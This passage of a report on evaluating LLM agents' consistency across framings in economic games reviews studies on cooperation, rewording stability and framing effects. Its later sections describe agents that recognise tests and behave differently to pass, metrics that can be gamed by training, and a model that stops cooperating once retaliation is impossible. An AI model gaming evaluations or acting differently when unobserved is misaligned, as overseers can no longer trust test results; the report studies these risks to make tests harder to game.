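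The Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment is a cleaner check because changing the stakes changes the right answer. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes when Rock meets Paper. The equilibrium is then to play Scissors 60% of the time and Rock and Paper 20% each, because only Scissors avoids the tripled stakes.

Many models continued to play the three actions about equally often. Their scores stayed near zero, which looks harmless because equilibrium play also averages zero. But an opponent who noticed could win an average of two thirds of a point per round by always playing Paper. These models would pass a test that measures only whether an agent's behaviour stays the same, even though they can be exploited.

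A tester can give an agent with two actions four versions of a game, pairing the original or new labels with the original or new payoffs. The agent should behave differently only when the payoffs change. If its choices follow the labels instead, it has probably memorised a textbook answer. If its choices never change, its perfect invariance score is not good evidence that it understood any of the games.

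### Predicting conduct in longer tasks

A firm cares how an agent behaves in negotiations that take hours, so a one-decision game is useful only if it helps predict that behavior. Nobody seems to have tested whether invariance scores predict it. The closest evidence is about how cooperatively models play, and comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026).

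Kumar and colleagues had 41 open-weight models play six group games. They then used each model to run teams of agents that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget, for 17,388 runs in total. They scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness, and tested whether behaviour in the games predicted these scores after controlling for model size and ordinary benchmark results.

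Behaviour in the games predicted the results, but often in different directions for different outcomes. The table shows the percentage-point change in each score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the behaviour.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the least effort sets everyone's payoff | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Taking from a shared pool to improve one's own work | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
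| Taking from a common resource | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (unclear) |
| Taking from a common resource when others can punish | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |

Models that took more from the shared pool to improve their own work produced worse reports on all three measures. Even this result, the clearest one, is hard to interpret as a lack of cooperation, because players in that game need to take something from the pool to succeed. If all ten players take 5 units each, both groups fail, while 6 units each is enough. A model that takes less is therefore not always a better team member.

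The large opposite effects on quality in the last two rows probably arise because the two games are similar. If models that take a lot in one also take a lot in the other, the regression can't separate the two games' effects well. For a model one standard deviation above average in both, it predicts a quality score 13 points higher, a change much smaller in size than either effect alone.

The published intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Eleven of the predictors, including all six game measures, differ only between models, and there are just 41 models. The regression has no term for other differences between models, so it treats thousands of runs as more independent than they are. Kumar and colleagues present the results as associations, not as proof that a cooperative disposition causes better teamwork.

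They also changed the prompt for the same models, which is a better test of whether altering behaviour in games carries over to other work. Asking agents to think about what others know and want made them play the games more cooperatively. In the science tasks, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by about 2 points but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. An intervention that improves an agent's game score may therefore do little to improve its other work.

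Tests of other traits have failed to predict behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with measures of their behaviour. The correlations were weakly positive at best and sometimes negative. Games at least record choices instead of self-descriptions, but choosing between two letters is still very different from negotiating.

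A short test can also miss behavior that appears only at the end of a long task. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of opening rounds and in more than half of games through round nine. It never cooperated in the tenth round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. A supplier's agent that behaved like this could seem dependable until the last delivery of a contract.

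Small framing effects can also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a friendly tone changes 5% of an agent's decisions, and each negotiation involves 20 decisions. If the changes are independent, 64% of negotiations will contain at least one changed decision. Some of these changes won't matter, and the agent may correct others later, so we can't predict how much the final price will move from an invariance score for single decisions.

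Researchers would need to measure both invariance scores and such effects in many models to find out whether the scores predict the effects. With 15 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.51 to be statistically significant, and with 41 models above about 0.31. A firm with one agent can more simply run the whole negotiation many times with the same offers in friendly and neutral messages, then compare the prices and terms the agent accepts.

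### Rewording tests outside games

Research on ordinary reasoning problems shows the same gap between stability and performance. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 problems in subjects such as physics and economics. The researchers reworded, shortened or lengthened each problem, changed the order of its facts, or placed it in an academic or business setting. They counted an answer as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05.

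| Model | Similarity to reference solution | Stable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% |

The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, ranked fourth in similarity to the reference solutions. Hermes-4-70B, whose solutions were the most similar, ranked second to last in stability. Choosing the most stable model would therefore mean giving up some quality, at least by this measure.

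Model size did not predict stability. De Zarzà and colleagues report that larger models within a family were less stable, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. The share of stable answers was lower for the larger Qwen3 model but much higher for the larger Hermes and gpt-oss models. By the average size of the changes, the larger model was less stable in the Hermes and Qwen3 families and more stable in gpt-oss.

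Several features of the experiment make even these comparisons uncertain. Each model answered each version once at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have differed even without any rewording. A limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off models that reason at length. One of the changes tested added a contrast with other scenarios, which de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning. Text similarity is also a rough measure of correctness, because a solution can closely match the reference and still end with the wrong number.

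Framing can change decisions with serious consequences even when the facts stay the same. *FRAGILE*, a benchmark of moral, medical and legal cases, varied the time span each description covered, its value-laden language and its vividness. On average, 28.6% of decisions changed, consistently in the direction the frame favoured. Telling the models which values to follow did not reliably prevent this. A purchasing agent may therefore still respond to a warm message after its user has told it to care only about price.

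### Recognising the test and training for it

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma normally cooperates in 10% of business trials and 90% of friends trials, which gives an invariance score of 0.47. If it recognises half of the trials of each kind as tests and always defects in those, its cooperation rates fall to 5% and 45%, and its score rises to 0.83. The agent would seem much more stable in the test than it is in real use.

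*GT-HarmBench* checked for this by having Claude Sonnet 5 read the reasoning of ten models and look for cases in which a model recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour to pass. The average rate was 0.34%, and no model exceeded 2%. If such cases are really this rare, they hardly affect the score. Even at 2%, the score in the example would rise only from 0.47 to 0.49.

The true rate could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *GT-HarmBench* also used realistic stories for its main results, while a bare payoff table looks much more like an experiment. If a model recognises the table as a test but not the story, it may give a textbook answer to the table and its usual answer to the story. That would lower its invariance score for a reason that might never arise in deployment. Testers should repeat the check for each new model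 and each family of frames, and compare the results with any logs they have of the agent's real negotiations.

Developers could also train a model to score well without making it more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising a reliability metric can create false confidence if it leaves the causes of failure in place. The invariance score is particularly easy to raise. Replacing half of GPT-4's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma with coin tosses would give cooperation rates of 25% in the business framing and 74% in the friends framing, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.82. Training it to cooperate every time would raise the score to 1, but cooperating would be the wrong choice in every game for a user who wants only points.

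Testers can make this harder by keeping some frames and payoff tables private and replacing them regularly. If only the frames change, an agent that always defects will still pass. The private set should therefore also include games with different dominant actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Prisoner's Delight, presented in the same stories with the same labels. An agent can then do well only by changing its choice when the payoffs change and keeping it when only the story changes.
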